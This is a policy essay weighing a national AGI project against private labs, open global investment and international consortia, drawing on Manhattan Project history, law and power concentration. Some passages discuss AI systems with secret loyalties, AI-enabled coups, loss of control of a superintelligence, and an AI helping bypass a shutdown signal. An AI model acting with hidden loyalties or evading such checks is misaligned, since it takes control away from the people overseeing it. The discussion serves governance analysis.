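In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes such a project as a desert compound filled with top researchers and with chips obtained under the Defense Production Act. The commission's actual proposal was closer to state direction of private laboratories than to a secret project. It asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the military's highest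 priority rating.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could safely handle superintelligence, and he expected the AI laboratories to join the government project more or less voluntarily.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying for them. The Act probably doesn't allow that. It lets officials put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from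 Congress. Ackerman's plan would therefore need a new law, and the owners would have a strong claim to compensation because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes. Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that general taxes and regulations could address the same concerns. He also mentions reports that senior officials had discussed stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

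Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in September that he hoped the government would not take such stakes, according to BOL News. The administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions.

If the government owned half of every company in the industry, it would earn half the profit whichever company won a customer, so it would have less financial interest in competition. Google's stake in Anthropic weakens Google's interest in competition in a similar way. A golden share avoids this problem because it carries a veto but no claim on profits. The government could use that veto to stop two leading laboratories from merging.

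The heads of the leading laboratories have asked for more government involvement but not nationalization. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects that they want to shift their legal liabilities to the state, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

### What the US government runs

In 2025 Bostrom knew of no frontier project run by a national government, and none of the main American programmes of late 2026 is one. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025, is building a platform that uses federal scientific data to train AI for research, according to A&O Shearman's *New AI Action Plan executive order* (2025). The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, coordinates policy and will not work as a research laboratory,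 according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around early February 2027.

Clayton's stated aim is to stay ahead. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." An office with that aim has little reason to slow the leading American developer, unless it comes to see American companies as a greater danger than China.

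The government mostly directs private laboratories through contracts and informal pressure. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June an executive order encouraged developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, but the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models are covered, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

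A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much pressure the government can apply to a supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

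Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, money and customers. A government laboratory could not have taken the Pentagon to court. But the refusal had limited effect, because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Having several laboratories protected Anthropic's right to refuse, but it also gave the government another supplier.

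### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, and the US Army took charge of the work in 1942. By late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, but almost all his colleagues stayed and the work continued at full speed. An AI project that a government starts to beat China could similarly continue after China has fallen behind.

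Few elected officials could object to the Manhattan Project. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Truman, then vice president, did not know of it until Roosevelt died in April 1945. That July, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan the chance to accept them. They sent it through official channels, and it did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

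After the war, Congress made the technology a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material and control of the plants that produced it, so no American company could build a bomb. The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

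The United States meanwhile offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from mining onwards. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would surrender its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first, so each side was asking the other to take the greater risk. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

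The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. The CIA had thought the most likely date was mid-1953. The Soviet programme had able scientists and a detailed description of the American design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. The American state monopoly, which had worked very well at keeping out American companies, therefore did not stop another great power from building a bomb.

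### Where the comparison fails

A lead in AI might give a government project a greater advantage than the United States had during its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs, which did not make it a singleton. The United States had few bombs, perhaps 50 in the middle of 1948, and they couldn't help design better bombs, whereas AI systems can help design better AI systems. If capability doubled every four months, a project with a 49-month lead would be about 5,000 times as capable as its rival, and it might also use that capability to stop the rival from catching up.

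A single spy could also end a national monopoly on machine intelligence much faster than one on the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. A country that stole model weights would need only chips to run them.

Private companies already lead in AI and have the money to fund it, whereas no company was selling atomic bombs in 1942. Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $120 billion, not much more than the $110 billion that OpenAI raised from investors in February 2026. A government project today would mainly take over existing work.

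The bomb also had no aims of its own. Its makers did consider that they might lose control of the first explosion and ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable probability at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. Nobody has calculated the risk of losing control of a superintelligence the way physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

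### The case for a government project

Security is probably the best argument for putting the work in one place. A government can offer secure buildings, background checks and counter-intelligence on a scale that companies struggle to match. One project also gives thieves fewer systems to attack. If each owner faces the 5% yearly risk of theft used earlier, four laboratories together face about a 19% yearly risk of at least one theft. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that one project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It also points out that the government could protect several laboratories.

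Public ownership could also make the developer more accountable. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. The Constitution's limits on searches and censorship generally bind the government but not private companies, and Congress can cut off a public project's money. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb under civilian control and gave a congressional committee a legal right to information about the work.

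A public laboratory would not have to please investors or release a product before a competitor did, so its staff could spend a year on safety research that would never earn money. But ministers and generals also set deadlines, and in a contest with China they might set shorter ones than shareholders do.

The most important benefit of a merged project is that it could afford more time for safety. Suppose the leading American laboratory is one month ahead of the next and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. It can pause for only a month before it loses first place. If the American laboratories merged, they could pause for six months before China caught up. Pooling their chips might extend that lead. By the formula used earlier for breakups, combining the compute of four equal companies would put them about ten months ahead of their previous schedule if compute was growing fivefold a year.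 A project that used those months for safety tests could be much safer than four companies in a race.

It might not use them that way. Forethought says that China might pool its own laboratories in response, which could cancel the gain, and that bureaucracy or a loss of new ideas might slow the merged project. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

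Some people want to design a single project early because they think centralization is inevitable. Forethought agrees that this would be wise if centralization were inevitable, but doubts that it is. For example, if selling AGI brings in more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get what they need for national security through contracts.

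### Losing the rivals that check each other

Independent laboratories can test each other's models, hire each other's dissatisfied staff and expose each other's mistakes. Forethought argues that merging them into one government project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Merging them would also remove the commercial reason to sell the best systems widely, so everyone outside the project would have weaker AI to defend themselves with.

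A government can preserve some rivalry inside a public monopoly. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory, in Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two laboratories have reviewed each other's designs ever since. An AI project could also have two teams, each with its own models and chips. The teams might well catch each other's technical errors, but both would answer to the same president, so they would offer little protection if the danger came from the president.

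A merger could also be temporary. President Woodrow Wilson took control of America's private railways in December 1917, and the government ran them as one system until it gave them back in March 1920. The tracks and trains were still in separate places, so the old companies could start again. But AI researchers who had worked together for two years would leave with the same ideas and copies of the same models, and the government might keep the best system for itself.

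### Force, secrecy and automated staff

A head of government with sole control of the leading AI would already have legal authority and command of the armed forces, whereas a company that wanted to rule the country would first have to overcome its government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how a small group might exploit such a position. Its leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them, build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or keep for themselves the systems best at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

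An elected government has internal checks that a company lacks. Courts can declare an order illegal, legislators can impeach, and state governors control forces of their own. These are advantages over a private monopoly, but they depend on people knowing what is happening and being able to refuse to cooperate.

Secrecy weakens the first of these conditions. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court let it withhold the report even from the judge. When the family of one victim obtained the report decades later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and no details of the secret equipment. A government AI project would probably classify far more, including its safety tests.

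Congress can give some of its members access to secret projects. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint congressional committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee's members saw secrets that the public did not. A similar committee with its own technical staff could examine an AI project. The committee would help most if the project could not choose which results to show it.

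Staff have often provided the last check. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or raising the alarm. The chance that all of them go along with it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

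If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only two people, that chance rises to 81%. In practice people influence one another, so one person's decision to refuse or obey may lead others to do the same. But automation still reduces the number of people who have to agree.

Developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders and let outside experts test them for hidden loyalties. This might make an automated army safer than a human one, since soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders. These safeguards work only if the leaders cannot secretly retrain the systems. Several people from different institutions would have to approve any change, and outsiders would need to check that the approved version was the one in use. Forethought doubts that anything would stop a single project from ignoring such safeguards once it had enormous power.

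### How other states would respond

Soviet scientists were already working on an atomic bomb in 1945, but Stalin made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. An American project that openly aimed to dominate the world through AI could likewise lead China to make building its own AI a top priority. Bostrom thinks foreign powers would have more reason to build their own systems if the US government owned the leading project than if they could invest in it.

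Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage as well as imitation. In their view, a state cannot tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because it loses if the rival succeeds and may be destroyed if the rival loses control. It would therefore disable the project before either happens. It could start with spying, then corrupt the training runs, then attack the data centre's power or cooling over the internet, and bomb the building as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem because, by their estimate, construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

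If states would attack any rival that pulled far ahead, the threat of attack would itself help to prevent a singleton. The same argument applies to a private laboratory with an equally large lead. But states would have to notice the danger in time and agree on what justified an attack. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better training method. A state that attacked too early could start a war over a system that was never dangerous, and if it waited too long, its cyberattacks might no longer work.

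Centralization might also slow the race, because a country with a two-year lead has less need to hurry than one with a two-month lead, and China might lack the chips to respond. Forethought accepts that this could happen but thinks China would more likely speed up. The history of the atomic bomb supports that view, though it is only one case.

### Whether officials have the skill

Governments pay less than AI companies, hire more slowly and have little experience training frontier models. If a takeover drove away the best researchers, the state might own many chips but only an ageing model. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large share of the top researchers an American project would need are Chinese nationals, whom security officials might refuse to clear.

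The Manhattan Project dealt with this by using contractors. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, for a fee of one dollar plus its costs, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. A modern project could leave laboratory staff with their current employers and pay the companies to do the work. That would preserve the staff's expertise, but the companies would keep much of the practical control, because officials could not easily judge what the contractors told them.

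A less skilled project would be a smaller threat to the rest of the world, but it would be a poor way to prevent a singleton, since a foreign state or an independent company could overtake it.

### Antitrust law and the state

A rival could not use American antitrust law against a federal AI project. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that made mail sacks accused the US Postal Service of trying to suppress competition in their production. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Postal Service is part of the US government and therefore not a "person" under the Sherman Act. The same reasoning would protect a federal laboratory that bought every advanced chip for sale or refused to share its models, even if it did so only to keep competitors out.

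Congress can remove this protection. In 2006 it made the Postal Service subject to antitrust law for products that compete with private ones, such as parcels. It could do the same for an AI project's commercial services, though hardly for secret military research. Private companies do not automatically gain the government's immunity by working for it or selling it shares, so Intel, which sold it shares, remains subject to the Sherman Act. Antitrust law would therefore still partly apply to a project run through contractors unless Congress exempted it.

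European law is stricter on this point. Article 106 of the EU's main competition treaty applies the usual rules to state-owned companies unless those rules would prevent a company from performing a public service the state has assigned to it. Another article lets governments protect their essential security interests in the arms trade. A member state would probably rely on both exceptions if the Commission challenged its AI project.

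### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's "Open Global Investment" model is meant to spread control of advanced AI without creating a new public body. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He suggests that a single foreign country might hold up to about 20% of a company. The host government could still forbid a dangerous product or stop development, but it would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom argues that both the company and the state would have real power, and that rich and influential investors in many countries would have reasons to defend the arrangement.

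He also claims that it would be fairer than nationalization, and he measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own something in equal shares and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is

*G* = 1 − *p*.

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a US project that they controlled equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that ownership of the world's shares is already slightly more even, at 0.90 to 0.92.

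These figures describe who would profit, and control could be much more concentrated. In his illustration, an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share may have 1,000. If founders held only 1% of the shares and all the rest were ordinary, the founders would have

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 91%

of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely. A law that adopted his model would need to limit such shares, or a few people could control AGI with the world's money.

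To protect foreign investors, he proposes that data centres stop running unless enough countries keep sending them a coded signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the company down. This is one of the few proposals that would give outsiders a physical check on the leading project. But a government determined to seize the data centres might replace the chips or bypass the signal requirement, perhaps with help from the AI itself.

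*Open global investment comparisons and critique* collects the main objections. Some critics doubt that any government can credibly promise to leave such a valuable company alone. Bostrom replies that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports the critics, because officials threatened to override the company's terms over a single contract. Other critics say that open global investment would change little and would not stop misuse or an AI that escapes control. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for most of these dangers, and that hentends the model as a practical arrangement for the years before superintelligence.

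The researcher Wei Dai objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom thinks it may be unfair to punish people financially after the fact for responding to existing incentives. He prefers moral criticism and accepts higher taxes as long as they stay well below 100%.

### CERN and Intelsat

International projects are another way to avoid control by one state. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member governments, each of which has one vote in its council. Intelsat, which began building a global satellite communications network in the 1960s, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment and use. The United States dominated it at first and gradually gave other members more power. A "CERN for AI" would share control more equally, but the largest powers would accept an "Intelsat for AI" more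 readily.

*Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates these designs partly from Bostrom's views and partly from its own judgement.

| Design | Concentration of power | Effect on international conflict | Time to set up | Difficulty of keeping secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National "Manhattan Project" | High | Increases it | Years | Low |
| CERN for AGI | High | Reduces it | Years | High |
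| Intelsat for AGI | Medium | Reduces it | Years | High |
| Open Global Investment, one company | Low | Reduces it | Months | Medium |
| Open Global Investment, several companies | Very low | Reduces it | Months | Medium |

The "low" rating for a single company is too generous. The company would be the officially favoured monopoly described earlier, so the world would depend on one developer however many people owned its shares. CERN's "high" rating also needs qualifying, because many governments would share control of the project. Whether that is safer than having several rivals depends on how easily a few member governments could take it over.

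An international consortium like CERN or Intelsat would not prevent competition just by existing. Despite Intelsat, the Soviet Union and its allies set up their own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, and several countries launched national systems. To become the world's only AGI project, a consortium would need its members to ban all others, which would require the kind of verified treaty on compute described earlier. It would also employ people from many countries, some of whom would have been sent to spy. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft of a treaty, but presents the work as unfinished.

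The Baruch Plan failed over who would give up power first, and an AI consortium would face the same problem. The leading country would have to share its models before it could be sure that others had closed their secret projects. Countries could reduce the risk by sharing in stages, with each side releasing models or admitting inspectors only after the other has done its part. This works if no single stage gives either side enough to win outright.

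Forethought favours limiting what a central project may do. The project could, for example, train the basic models and test their safety, then be required to supply models nearly as good as its best to several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several laboratories could remain independent but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain about this and thinks good design matters more than the number of projects.

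It also suggests a rule for whichever project leads, that it must sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the amount needed every eight months, effective compute grows by a factor of

5 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 14

each year, so a tenfold gap represents about ten months of progress. The rule would let the leader keep an advantage of that size and no more, as long as the rivals still owned enough chips to run what they bought. A government that had already moved the country's chips into its own project would have to give some of them back.
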